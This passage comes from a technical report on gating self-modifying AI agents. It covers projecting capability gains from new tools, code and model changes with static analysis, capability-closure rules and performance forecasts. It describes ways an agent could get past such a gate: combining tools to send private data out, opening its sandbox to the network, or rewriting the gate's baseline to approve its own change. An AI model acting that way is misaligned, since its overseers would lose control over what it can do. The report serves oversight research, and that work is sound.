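Later work has made parts of this process more systematic. In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) have the scientist divide a subject into areas and then into capabilities before writing any tasks. For mathematics, the scientist produced 78 capabilities in 10 areas, with 8,529 tasks. They note that a single domain can contain thousands of capabilities, each needing dozens or hundreds of tasks to measure reliably, so testing everything is too expensive.

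Their solution is to test some capabilities and predict the others. A program converts each capability's description into a point, with similar descriptions close together. It estimates the score at an untested point from the scores nearby, and chooses the next test that should most reduce the uncertainty in its estimates. This assumes that scores change smoothly between similar capabilities, which may be good enough for estimating how well a model does at mathematics overall, but a gate must also detect exceptions. If an agent fails at nearly every kind of attack on a server and succeeds at one, a prediction based on similar attacks will probably miss the one that works.

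*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus et al., 2026) extends the task generator of Automated Capability Discovery to build new models. The method merges existing models while the scientist writes harder, easier or different tasks, and it keeps the models whose skills complement one another. It also discards tasks that no model can solve. This makes sense for training, but a gate should keep such tasks if they are valid, because a task that the present agent fails and the candidate solves belongs in D.

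*EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) automates the diagnosis of a model's failures. The system looks for patterns in the questions the model gets wrong, tests possible explanations and then tries repairs. It starts from a fixed set of questions with known answers, so it can't find an ability that those questions don't test.

The table shows how much the length of a list depends on who makes it and how.

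| List | What it describes | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | AI and robotics in general | 9 indicators with five levels each |
| Burnell and colleagues | Any AI system | 10 faculties |
| Lu and colleagues, with GPT-4o proposing | GPT-4o | 1,330 tasks in 25 clusters |
| Lu and colleagues, with Claude Sonnet 3.5 proposing | GPT-4o | 2,873 tasks in 46 clusters |
| Afkanpour and colleagues | Mathematics only | 78 capabilities in 10 areas |

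### Estimating what is still unseen

Even if a tester can't finish the list, it would help to know how much is missing. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a method for this that came out of his work with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. Suppose a tester draws n tasks at random, and N₁ kinds of task appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next task will be of a new kind is

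N₁ / n

If a tester samples 1,000 tasks and 60 kinds of task appear exactly once, there is about a 6% chance that the next task will be of a kind the tester hasn't seen.

This works because the order of the draws is arbitrary. If the tester draws one more task, making 1,001, that task is of a new kind exactly when no other task in the sample is of that kind. Each of the 1,001 tasks is equally likely to be the only one of its kind, so the chance that the last one is of a new kind is the expected number of kinds that appear once among them, divided by 1,001.

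*Forking* (2026) gives the same argument in symbols. Let p be the probability of drawing a particular kind of task. The chance that this kind is absent from the first n draws and appears in the next is p(1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it appears exactly once in n + 1 draws is (n + 1)p(1 − p)ⁿ, since it could appear at any of the n + 1 positions. Summed over all kinds, the first expression is the probability that the next draw is a new kind, and the second is the expected number of kinds that appear exactly once in n + 1 draws. The first sum therefore equals the second divided by n + 1, whatever the probabilities are. Using n draws instead of n + 1 makes little difference when n is 1,000.

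The 6% is a probability and gives little indication of how many kinds are missing. There could be 60 unseen kinds that each make up one task in 1,000, or 6,000 that each make up one in 100,000. In either case, the tester would expect about 60 kinds to appear once. The figure also doesn't indicate whether the missing kinds are dangerous. A dangerous kind that makes up one task in 10,000 has a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000.

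The estimate also applies only to tasks drawn in the same way as the tester's sample. If the 1,000 tasks come from ordinary programming requests, the 6% is the chance that the next ordinary request will be of a new kind. An attacker trying to make the agent do something unusual will not choose requests from that distribution, and may find a new kind on the first attempt.

The draws must also be independent, which rules out applying the formula directly to the archive from Automated Capability Discovery. The scientist sees earlier tasks and is told to propose something different, and the filter removes tasks that are too similar. If each of the 1,330 remaining tasks counts as its own kind, every kind appears exactly once, and the formula gives 100%. A tester who wants a meaningful estimate should have the scientist write each task without seeing the others, and keep the repeats.

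The tester must also decide which tasks are of the same kind before counting. If every task with different wording is a separate kind, 1,000 tasks may contain 1,000 kinds that each appear once, and the estimate is again 100%. If the tester sorts the same tasks into 25 broad kinds, each may appear many times, and the estimate falls to 0% even though the agent has not changed.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, show how much an estimate of unseen capabilities can depend on what is counted. Models often give inconsistent or exaggerated answers when asked how many theorems they know, so the researchers asked them to name theorems, checked the names against reference sites and counted how often each one appeared. They then used a smoothed version of the Good–Turing method to predict how many more theorems would appear if they asked 100 times as many questions.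 When they counted only names that include the word "theorem", GPT-4o had named 702, and the estimated total was 1,189. When they also accepted lemmas, laws, conjectures and similar items, it had named 974, and the estimated total was 2,410. The estimated number still unseen nearly tripled, from 487 to 1,436.

Li and colleagues tested the estimates by hiding part of the data and predicting it. The predictions matched the real counts, but these tests extended the sample by at most three times its size, while the totals depend on extending it by 100 times. The totals also changed with the prompt and with the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's answers are. They probably don't measure what a model knows. By the stricter count, the estimate was 201 theorems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1,162 for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weights model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably kept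 naming the same famous theorems and could have discussed many others if asked about them.

Theorems are also an unusually easy case because they have names. Li and colleagues point out that knowing a theorem's name is different from understanding it, and that programs have difficulty identifying the techniques in a proof. "Finding a way into a server" is closer to a proof technique than to a theorem's name, so a developer would have to solve this identification problem before using the method on the competences that are most important for a gate to check.

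### Hazard lists and inventories

Before releasing a model, AI developers usually test for a short list of hazardous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon, rather than attempting a full inventory. This works like a denylist. For each hazard, a developer can hire experts to write realistic tasks, decide in advance what score is too high, and try hard to get the model to succeed.

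Concentrating on a few hazards makes the results much more informative. Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 attempts. If there are five hazards, each gets 2,000. If the agent's true success rate on one of them were as high as 0.15%, those attempts would include at least one success 95% of the time, so 2,000 failures are good evidence that the rate is lower. If the developer spreads the same attempts over an inventory of 1,000 kinds of task, each gets ten. Ten failures are equally strong evidence only that the rate is below about 26%. (Both figures assume independent attempts under the same conditions, and a better prompt could raise either rate.)

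*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* distinguishes claims that a capability is completely absent, partially present, or robustly present. An inventory can easily support a claim that a capability is partially present, because a few successes are enough. With more attempts and varied wording, it can also support a claim that the capability is robustly present. Hazard tests can support both claims for the hazards on the list. They can also make absence more plausible, but they can't prove it.

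Neither hazard tests nor an inventory can show that D lies within the allowlist L. Hazard tests cover only the capabilities on the hazard list, so they miss others that the allowlist doesn't permit. An inventory covers more capabilities but misses any that the scientist never proposes, and ten failed attempts are weak evidence that a capability is not in K(a').

The two methods are more useful together. If an inventory of the coding agent contains one surprising success, such as a script that gets around a login page, the developer can add that ability to the hazard list, write a proper set of tasks for it and use the next 2,000 attempts to test it. Lu and colleagues advise using Automated Capability Discovery to supplement existing safety tests, not replace them.

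## Projecting what new tools and code let an agent reach

When an agent proposes a new tool, the developer can usually inspect the tool's code before using it. Static analysers, which are programs that examine code without running it, suit tools well because they can start from a list of operations that affect anything outside the tool, such as opening a file or a network connection, and look for code that leads to them.

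### Following calls through the code

Google released Capslock, an analyser of this kind for packages (bundles of reusable code) in the programming language Go, in 2023. The tool's documentation, Google's *capslock* (2025), defines a package's capabilities as the privileged operations it can reach through Go's standard library, either directly or through other packages. In the terms used here, these are mostly affordances, since the surrounding system may still block the operations.

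Suppose the coding agent's web tool has a function that calls a third-party download package, which calls the standard function for opening a network connection. Capslock maps which functions may call which others, finds this chain, and reports that the tool has the capability NETWORK. Other capabilities it reports include FILES for file access and EXEC for starting another program.

Capslock's *Know what your dependencies can do* reports the tool's results on malicious code from a 2022 attack. Capslock gave one small function six labels, including NETWORK, EXEC and READ_SYSTEM_STATE. The code sent the machine's environment variables (settings that often include passwords) over the network and ran commands it received from elsewhere. Harmless code can also have many labels. In Google's examples, Capslock reports EXEC, FILES and several others when run on itself. The labels show a reviewer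 where to look, but the reviewer still has to decide whether the code's purpose explains them.

For a gate, the change in labels matters more than their number. Google ran Capslock on the Go packages covered by deps.dev, its site for information about open-source software. McClintock and Dethridge report in *Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev* that fewer than 2% of version updates added a capability, so a person reviewing only those updates would have little to read. The rate would probably be higher for self-modifications, because agents often propose a tool to do something new. McClintock and Dethridge also found that 9% of Go packages depend, through other packages, on code that can start other programs.

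### Checking an update against a baseline

git-pkgs' *capcheck* (2026) turns Capslock into a check on updates. A developer runs it once, and it writes the project's current capabilities to a file, the baseline. Whenever the code changes, capcheck runs the analysis again and compares the result with the baseline. If a package has gained a capability, the check fails and prints the chain of calls responsible. The developer can then remove the call or accept it by updating the baseline.

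This is the subtraction from the start of the report, applied to Capslock's capability labels. K(a) is the baseline, K(a') is the new analysis, and D is the set of new labels. Initially no new labels are permitted, so any label in D blocks the update until somebody accepts it. Developers can also list labels for capcheck to ignore, which act as an allowlist. The sample configuration ignores FILES, NETWORK, REFLECT and RUNTIME because they are noisy for most projects. With that configuration, capcheck would not flag the coding agent's web tool.

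The change would also pass if the agent put the web tool in a package that already had network access. This could easily happen, since a harness that uses a hosted model needs a connection to reach it. By default, capcheck reports only when a package gains a capability. A finer setting reports whenever a new function reaches an existing capability, which would catch the web tool but make the baseline much longer and more likely to change. The finer setting is probably worth using for the part of the harness that contains the tools.

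The baseline also depends on the operating system, because Go compiles different files for each. A baseline made on a Mac won't match one made on Linux, so a developer has to analyse the agent for the system it will run on. The agent must not be able to write the baseline or the configuration, because a coding agent that can commit files to its own repository could run the update command and approve its own proposal.

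### What the analysis misses and over-reports

Static analysis over-reports because it follows paths that the program may never take. Suppose the web tool can save a page to disk only when a certain setting is on, and the harness always leaves it off. Google's *Caveats* explains that Capslock assumes every block of code in a function might run, so it would still report FILES. Similarly, a call may go to one of several functions depending on an object's type, and Capslock may include types that never occur there. In the new analysis such mistakes reduce only the gate's completeness, but in the baseline they can hide a capability gained later.

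Capslock can't analyse code written in C or assembly, or determine what another program will do once the tool has started it. Nor can it follow a Go program that overwrites its own code through "unsafe" pointers, which can produce any behaviour. Capslock reports most such features as capabilities in their own right. This is a good rule for any projection, because the part nobody could analyse then appears in D and someone has to approve it. However, Capslock doesn't warn about data races, in which two parts of a program use the same variable at once and at least one changes it. According to Google, certain data races can also produce arbitrary behaviour.

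The labels are also coarse. If an update makes the web tool contact a stranger's server instead of a documentation site, the NETWORK label doesn't change. Labels don't show whether a tool does its job properly either. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes an agent that wrote a tool for finding personal details in customer data and later reused it on medical data. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which someone could use to identify the patients. An analyser would have found no new operation, because only the data had changed.

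Static analysis catches some changes that a tool's description hides. In the earlier example of a test runner that secretly sends out its results, the new code contains a chain of calls to the network, so NETWORK appears in D.

A developer could instead run the tool and record what it does. Harvey's *Measuring Least Privilege* describes an experimental version of Capslock for the Rust language that can either analyze a program's code statically or run the program and record its requests to the operating system. The recording leaves out operations that never happen, but it also misses any paths that the run doesn't trigger, and the developer has to trust the program or isolate it before running it. Static analysis in Rust covers many more paths but can't track what happens inside libraries written in C.

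GoLeash is a system that monitors Go programs as they run. *GoLeash* (2025) reports that, on packages that ran, it detected one class of injected malicious code more often than the static analyzer Capslock did, by an average of 64.9 percentage points. This comparison comes from GoLeash's own developers and leaves out packages that the programs included but never ran, which only Capslock could examine. A gate that has to decide before a tool is in use should therefore use a test run in addition to static analysis. The run can confirm that the tool does something, but seeing no such behavior doesn't show that a path reported by static analysis is harmless.

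Capslock's methods currently cover Go, Rust and Java, so a developer needs a different analyser for the many agent tools written in Python. Standing instructions and saved memories are text that a model interprets, and they contain no calls for an analyser to follow.

### Tools in combination

The code in the 2022 attack could steal passwords only because it could both read the machine's settings and use the network. An agent can combine tools in the same way, even if they come from different authors and never call each other, because the model can pass one tool's output to another. Analysing each tool separately won't reveal what the agent can do with them together.

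*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) gives an example in which no data leaves the organisation. A database tool may handle confidential records, and a planning tool has only the weaker controls required for internal material. Each works correctly on its own, but if the agent passes the database tool's output to the planning tool, the planning tool processes confidential records without the controls they require.

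To calculate such combinations, a developer can write them down as rules. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, uses a structure called a capability hypergraph. An ordinary graph has arrows from one point to another. In a directed hypergraph, an arrow can start from several points at once. Here the points are capabilities, and an arrow from the set S to the capability t means that an agent with everything in S can also do t. Having only part of S is not enough. (If a combination yields several capabilities, one can write a separate rule for each.)

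The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is the smallest set that contains A and everything the rules add to it. In other words, one starts with A, applies every rule whose conditions are met, and repeats until nothing new appears. If A contains what the present agent's tools provide directly, and A' what the candidate's tools provide, then the capability difference is

D = cl(A') \ cl(A)

### The coding agent's web tool

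The coding agent wants to add a tool that requests any web address. Suppose the company likes the idea and puts "send web requests" on its allowlist. The tests run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can do, and this one blocks network access. The relevant capabilities are:

1. read the private repository
2. run its tests
3. write local files
4. send a web request to any address
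5. read public documentation
6. send private data out
7. run a stranger's code

Capabilities 1 to 5 are on the allowlist, and 6 and 7 are not. The developer writes three rules:

- r₁: {4} → 5, because the agent can request a documentation page
- r₂: {1, 4} → 6, because it can put the company's source code in a request
- r₃: {2, 3, 4} → 7, because it can download code, save it as a test and run it

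The present agent has A = {1, 2, 3}. Every rule needs capability 4, so none applies, and cl(A) is also {1, 2, 3}. The candidate has A' = {1, 2, 3, 4}. Spera's algorithm finds its closure by giving each rule a counter, which starts at the number of capabilities the rule needs. The algorithm also keeps a worklist, which at first contains A'. It repeats these steps until the worklist is empty:

1. Take a capability off the worklist.
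2. Subtract one from the counter of every rule that needs it.
3. If a counter reaches zero, add that rule's result to the closure and the worklist, unless it is already in the closure.

| Capability taken off | Counter of r₁ | Counter of r₂ | Counter of r₃ | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | 2 | 3 | |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5, 6, 7 |

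No rule needs 5, 6 or 7, so the algorithm takes them off the worklist and stops. The closure of A' is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7}, and D = {4, 5, 6, 7}. Capabilities 6 and 7 are not on the allowlist, so the gate rejects the candidate. A gate that compared only the lists of tools would have computed D = {4} and accepted the candidate.

The algorithm is fast. Its running time is proportional to n + mk for n capabilities and m rules that each require at most k capabilities. This is because each capability enters the worklist at most once and each counter goes down at most k times. For 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules with up to four conditions each, that is at most about 21,000 basic steps.

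The result depends on the assumption that tests in the sandbox cannot reach the network. If they could, the present agent would already have capability 4, and therefore 5, 6 and 7. D would then be empty and the gate would accept the web tool, because the rule assumes that the present agent is within the allowlist.

The company could ask for a narrower tool that requests pages only from a few documentation sites. This would remove r₃ if nobody can post code on those sites. It might not remove r₂, because the agent could still put source code in a request to one of those sites. The developer has to decide whether that counts as sending private data out.

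### Where the rules come from

The closure is only as complete as the rules. Without r₂ and r₃, the example gives D = {4, 5} and the gate accepts the tool. As with abilities, there are too many combinations of tools to examine each by hand.

It helps to write rules for classes of tools. One rule might be that an agent with any tool that reads private data and any tool that sends data outside can send private data out. A developer then only has to determine which classes a new tool belongs to, and static analysis can help. Capslock, for example, would put the web tool in the class with network access, but a person would have to decide which files are private.

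*ToolGuardian* (2026) similarly collects evidence about tools, turns it into structured facts and applies rules to them. It reports that three implementations of the rules, one of which used a language model, all classified 20 test scenarios correctly. When the researchers removed the reasoning about combinations, the system made mistakes even though it had the same facts about each tool. But the test had few scenarios, and the combinations in it were short, such as reading sensitive data and then using the network. It doesn't show how well the rules would work on a long task where the agent rewrites the data several times before sending it. More detailed static evidence revealed more risky behaviour, but it also led to more restrictions on harmless tools with powerful functions.

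Some combinations are hard to put into rules because the agent performs them by reasoning. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) examines tasks in which an agent has six ordinary tools and receives a harmless request. No single tool output reveals anything sensitive, but the agent may be able to infer something private about the user from several of them together, even though nobody attacks the system and each tool works as described. Anyone writing a rule for this would have to foresee both the data and the inference. The closure also can't calculate whether the agent will make the inference, because that depends on the agent's competence.

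If a cautious rule author assumed that any two private sources might together reveal a third fact, the rules would put nearly everything in the closure, and the gate would reject nearly every tool. Surapani and colleagues name limits on aggregation, or what permitted actions may add up to, as one of the two main unsolved problems in authorising agents' actions.

A closure also doesn't represent order or time. Capabilities are permanent in this model, so adding one can never shrink the closure. The company might let the agent use the web tool only in sessions where it hasn't opened the repository. That could be a sensible restriction to enforce while the agent runs, but a closure that contains both capabilities will always include r₂'s result. The closure also doesn't grow when an edit deletes a safeguard, because rules can require that a capability be present but not that something be absent.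 A developer can work around this by adding a capability such as "send requests without the filter" whenever the filter is absent.

### Adding one tool or one rule

An agent that often modifies itself will usually change one thing at a time, so the gate shouldn't have to start over for every proposal. When the agent adds a tool, the developer can keep the old closure and counters, add the new capability to the worklist and let the algorithm continue. In the example, capabilities 1 to 3 have already reduced the three counters to 1 each. Adding capability 4 reduces them to zero, and the algorithm needs to process only capabilities 4 to 7.

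Spera also gives a method for adding a rule S → t, such as a newly discovered way to combine two tools. If everything in S is in the current closure, the agent can now do t, so the method adds t and continues the algorithm. If anything in S is missing, the closure stays the same, but the developer should still save the rule and its counter because a later tool may supply what is missing. Removing a tool or a rule is harder because the agent may have another way to reach the same result, so Spera's method recalculates the closure.

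Adding a rule can change the closure even when the agent stays the same. Suppose the company approved the web tool before anyone had written r₂. When a security researcher points out the problem and r₂ is added, the closure gains capability 6. The agent had this capability all along, so the earlier D was wrong. A gate that runs only when the agent proposes a change would miss the correction, so the developer should recheck the current agent whenever the rules change.

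### Two safe sets with an unsafe union

Spera proves that combining two acceptable sets of capabilities can produce an unacceptable one. The proof needs three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, and one rule:

{u₁, u₂} → f

The closure of {u₁} is {u₁} and the closure of {u₂} is {u₂}, but the closure of {u₁, u₂} is {u₁, u₂, f}. In the coding example, u₁ is reading the private repository, u₂ is sending web requests, and f is sending private data out.

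If every rule has only one condition, the closure of the union contains only what the two closures already contained. Each reachable capability lies at the end of a chain that starts from a single capability, which must belong to one of the two sets. A map that records only which capabilities each tool leads to may therefore look complete and still miss every combination that needs two tools.

The proof is very short, and Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have long known about the effect, but it has practical consequences. Approving each tool individually doesn't guarantee that the tools are acceptable together. The same is true of sub-agents. If one can read the repository, another can use the web, and they can exchange messages, the developer should calculate the closure of their combined capabilities.

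The order of proposals also matters. If an agent requests both the repository and the web tool, the gate rejects whichever it requests second. Neither is a problem on its own, so a developer who sees a rejection should consider whether it would be better to remove something the agent already has.

### How common such dependencies are

Spera reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks using several tools (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%) contained at least one step that depended on two or more capabilities together. The rate was 47.4% for the 500 tasks from ToolBench G3 and 36.5% for the 400 from TaskBench, both public collections.

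TaskBench comes with labels showing which tools depend on which others. For ToolBench, a program had to infer the dependencies. It counted a trajectory if the task used a capability that only a combination of others could unlock. Two people also labelled a tenth of the trajectories by hand. On the ToolBench sample, their agreement was 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

That agreement shows that the people understood the task in much the same way, but not how often the program was right. Spera accepts that the program may have systematically counted too many or too few. One team processed both collections, and its planned tests on two others were still pending when the paper came out. The confidence interval covers only sampling uncertainty.

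A companion paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), gives the same 42.6% and the same confidence interval for 900 sessions, but attributes them to a telecommunications system with 12 capabilities, a discrepancy that is unexplained. The figure is best read as a rough sign that joint dependencies are common in tasks designed to use several tools. It does not estimate how many are dangerous, because a joint dependency can be harmless. Booking a trip, for example, may require both a flight search and a hotel search.

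### The same calculation in Datalog

The companion paper shows that these closures are equivalent to programs in a simple form of Datalog, a language for drawing conclusions from facts in a database. "The agent has capability 4" becomes an entry in the database, and r₂ becomes "if the agent has capabilities 1 and 4, then it has capability 6". Running the program produces exactly the closure.

A developer can therefore use existing database software instead of writing the algorithm from scratch. Such software can also show which facts led to a conclusion. For capability 6, it would return the repository and the web tool, which is much more useful to a reviewer than a bare rejection. The equivalence also shows that rules of this kind can't count, so they can't express that an agent may send ten emails but not a thousand unless somebody adds separate capabilities for the two amounts.

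### Two mistaken claims

Two other claims in *Safety is Non-Compositional* are false, and both remain in the current version, dated March 2026. Neither affects the closure, the algorithm or the proof about unions, but a developer who relied on either claim could make poor decisions.

Spera claims that the gain from adding capabilities is submodular, meaning it has diminishing returns, so two additions can never gain more together than the sum of what they gain separately. The three-capability example contradicts this. Starting from nothing, adding u₁ or u₂ alone increases the size of the closure by 1, but adding both increases it by 3, because the closure then also includes f. *Safety as Computation* (2026), which uses the same framework, repeats the submodularity claim.

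The mistake matters because Spera uses it to claim that a simple method, adding whichever capability gains most at each step, achieves at least 63% of the best possible gain. Suppose a developer may add two of four tools, and each tool counts as one capability. Tools x and y each unlock one further capability, so each gains 2. Tools u₁ and u₂ gain only 1 each, but together they unlock 100 more. The method chooses x and y and gains 4, while the best choice, u₁ and u₂, gains 102. Someone looking for dangerous additions would make the same error if they ranked tools by what each unlocks on its own.

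Spera's other claim is that deciding whether a given set is minimally unsafe is coNP-complete. A set is minimally unsafe if its closure contains something forbidden but would not if any one member were removed. The claim would put this problem in a class for which nobody knows a fast method, but there is a fast method for this one. One calculates the closure of the whole set to confirm that it is unsafe, then removes each member in turn and calculates the closure of what remains. If all of these closures are safe, the set is minimal. There is no need to try removing several members at once, because removing more members can't enlarge the closure.

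A set of 20 capabilities therefore needs 21 closures, each very quick to compute. The problem could be coNP-complete only if every problem in coNP had a fast method (P = coNP), which most computer scientists doubt. *Capability Safety as Datalog* repeats this claim too.

The number of minimal unsafe sets can become unmanageable. Suppose a forbidden effect requires 20 kinds of access, and the agent can get each from either of two tools. There are then 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, minimal sets of tools that produce the effect. Spera suggests listing all such sets in advance to make later checks quicker, but this could be impractical for a large system. A gate doesn't need the list, because it only has to check one candidate and can calculate that candidate's closure directly.

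### Tools that run arbitrary code

All of this works best for tools that do something specific. Many agents also have a shell or another tool that runs whatever code the model writes. Capslock can report that such a tool starts other programs, but it can't analyse those programs because they don't exist yet, so the only safe projection is that the agent can do everything the environment permits.

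Suppose a sandbox permits 50 effects, and the allowlist contains 40 of them. The agent's current tools can produce 10 effects, all on the list. If the agent asks for a shell, the projection contains all 50 effects, so D has 40 members. Ten of those are not on the allowlist, so the gate rejects the shell. It would reject any other tool whose projection contains all 50 effects for the same reason, whatever the tool was for.

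If the agent had the shell from the beginning, the projection already contains all 50 effects. Adding any tool that runs inside the sandbox then leaves D empty, whether the tool formats dates or attacks servers. The new tool may make the agent faster or more reliable, but D doesn't measure such changes in competence.

The coding agent is in this position even without a shell, because it can write a test file and run it. The web tool in the example still added something because it ran in the harness, outside the sandbox, where the network was available. For an agent that can run code, where a new tool runs and which credentials it has therefore matter more than what its code is meant to do. Surapani and colleagues cite research showing that servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, often run with broad access to their host machine. A tool on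 such a server may have far more authority than the agent's sandbox allows.

The developer should compare everything the environment permits with the allowlist, and repeat the comparison when the environment changes. For example, suppose the coding agent proposes a one-line edit that opens the sandbox to the network. The edit adds no tool, but it would let the agent's tests send web requests, so D is {4, 5, 6, 7}, the same as for the web tool.

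## Projecting what a changed model can do

The methods for tools and code reveal little when an agent changes its weights, instructions or memory, or switches to another model. These changes usually leave tools and credentials alone, so a closure computed from them contains nothing new. The changes can still make the agent more competent, or more willing to do things it used to refuse.

The developer can either forecast the candidate's competence before making the change, or build the candidate in isolation and test it.

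### Forecasts from smaller or earlier models

AI developers can forecast a model's pretraining loss well. This loss measures how badly the model predicts text, and it falls smoothly as developers use more computing power (compute) to train the model. Scores on particular tasks are less regular. Some stay at the level of random guessing for a long time and then rise quickly.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, forecast such scores from a model's results on simpler benchmarks. They first reduce those results to a short list of numbers, S. For the 77 models they examined, three numbers accounted for about 97% of the variation in benchmark scores, and one alone for nearly 80%. They then fit a curve that relates S to the error rate E on a harder task:

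log(E / (1 − E)) ≈ β·S + α

They estimate the constants β and α from models that have already attempted the harder task. If a model doesn't exist yet, its compute C gives an estimate of S:

S ≈ θ·log(C) + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between families of models, because some developers get more ability out of the same compute.

Suppose S is a single number and the right-hand side of the first formula is 3 − 2S. When S is 0, 1, 2 and 3, the success rate is 5%, 27%, 73% and 95%. The model improves in equal steps, but someone who tested it only at S = 0 and S = 2 would see a sudden jump.

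Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting curves to 47 weaker models and predicting the scores of 30 stronger ones. The curves accurately predicted several abilities that other researchers had thought would appear without warning. In a separate test, the team used only weaker models to predict GPT-4's scores on two agent benchmarks.

This approach suits an agent that wants to switch to another published model, since the new model's benchmark results are often available and give S directly. It is much less useful when the agent fine-tunes its own model. Fine-tuning adds so little compute that the second formula would predict almost no change, yet *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training after pretraining can shift scores substantially. The developer could measure S on the fine-tuned model instead, but only after the fine-tuning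 is done. A summary that covers 97% of the variation on standard benchmarks may also miss a narrow ability that those benchmarks barely test.

Later work found that performance on many tasks doesn't follow a predictable curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) concludes that loss doesn't reliably predict task performance in most cases, even when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably, but also cites evidence that loss tracks capability when the pretraining data is fixed. An agent that trains on examples it chose changes the data, so a developer can't assume that the old relation between loss and capability still holds.

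A forecast also needs an assumption about how well people will use the model. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted that at the start of 2026, general-purpose agents that nobody had worked hard to improve would score 54% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and the best agents would score 87%.

### Fine-tuning as an early warning

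If every existing model scores at chance on a task, there is no trend to extrapolate, but fine-tuning the models on that task can provide information for a projection. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that weaker models began to succeed at a task after fine-tuning on it, and that with more training examples, even weaker models succeeded.

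They describe a model's score by

score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, and A is how fast the score rises once the ability appears. In this formula E is not an error rate but the loss at which the ability appears. Suppose B is 25%, A is 50 and E is 2.0. A model with a loss of 2.2 scores 25%, the same as guessing, and one with a loss of 1.8 scores 35%. If fine-tuning moves E to 2.3, the model with a loss of 2.2 scores 30%, so the ability is now visible in it.

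Snell and colleagues then fine-tune with different numbers of examples, D, and fit

E(D) = k·log(D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants. To forecast when an ordinary prompt will be enough, they set D to the handful of examples that the prompt contains. Using only models with 3 billion parameters, they predicted where larger models would begin to succeed on four benchmarks, and every prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss.

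The forecasts didn't reach far ahead. On two of the benchmarks, the method worked with models trained on about a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared, but on the other two it needed models trained on about half. When Snell and colleagues used still weaker models, some predictions failed badly. They also forecast that Llama 2 would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, but they couldn't check this forecast because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion.

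The forecasts matter less for a gate than their main finding, which is that fine-tuning on a few hundred examples was often enough to reveal an ability in a model that otherwise scored at chance. An agent that can fine-tune itself may therefore need only a small update to show abilities that no prompt would have revealed. A developer can look for these abilities by fine-tuning a copy first.

### Forecasts for a particular training run

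More recent methods forecast the result of one proposed run. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) trains a model for just 100 steps and records how the loss and other measurements change. It combines these with facts about the training data, such as its size and share of near-duplicates, and a small program predicts the run's score from the resulting 24 measurements.

They built the predictor from over 1,300 fine-tuning runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weights model, and tested it on 370 runs not used to build it. It predicted scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with a root-mean-square error of 1.47 percentage points. This measures the typical size of the errors, with extra weight on large ones. The predictions were within three points of the true score 95.1% of the time.

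The results were worse on two other models, for which Luo and colleagues had fewer past runs. On Llama-3-8B the error was 5.02 points, and 73.3% of forecasts were within three points, so the remaining forecasts must have missed by an average of at least 8.3 points, calculated the same way as the overall error. These misses matter most for a gate, because a developer who sees a good record on ordinary updates may trust the forecast on an unusual one.

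The predictor was also weaker at the top of the range. With a threshold of 50%, it caught 96% of the runs whose true score was above the threshold. With a threshold of 70%, which only about 3% of runs passed, it caught 84%. Luo and colleagues designed it to save compute by avoiding runs that will fail, and they note that failures are often easier to detect than successes. A gate must instead detect runs that succeed at something the allowlist doesn't permit. Luo and colleagues also warn against treating the tool as a safety filter. It can forecast only a score that somebody has measured on many earlier runs. The experiments also used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model.

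A total score can hide which problems the model has learned to solve. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) examined 18 training runs on two small models, using competition mathematics. Duan focused on problems the original model solved less than about 10% of the time, where a new capability is most likely to appear, and asked whether anyone could have predicted which would improve.

Runs by different groups largely agreed on the answer, so there was something to predict. Duan measures the fraction of it that a forecast captures as

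ρ² / R

where ρ is the correlation between the forecast and the average improvement, and R is how reliable that average is. On one of the models, the best forecast had a correlation of 0.52 and the highest achievable correlation, √R, was 0.95. The forecast therefore captured 0.52² / 0.95², or 30%. On the other model the figure was 24%. Predicting the final success rate was easier, at 54% and 58%, because a model that was already better at a problem tends to stay better at it. The capability difference D depends on the improvement, so a developer who judges a method by how well it forecasts final scores will overestimate its value to a gate.

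Improvements in an earlier run of the same model predicted those in a new run better than all the advance signals combined. The correlation was 0.52 for one model and 0.34 for the other, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for the signals. Runs of the two different models had little in common. If an agent retrains itself repeatedly, the developer should therefore keep test results from previous candidates, including rejected ones, because they may help predict the next candidate's results.

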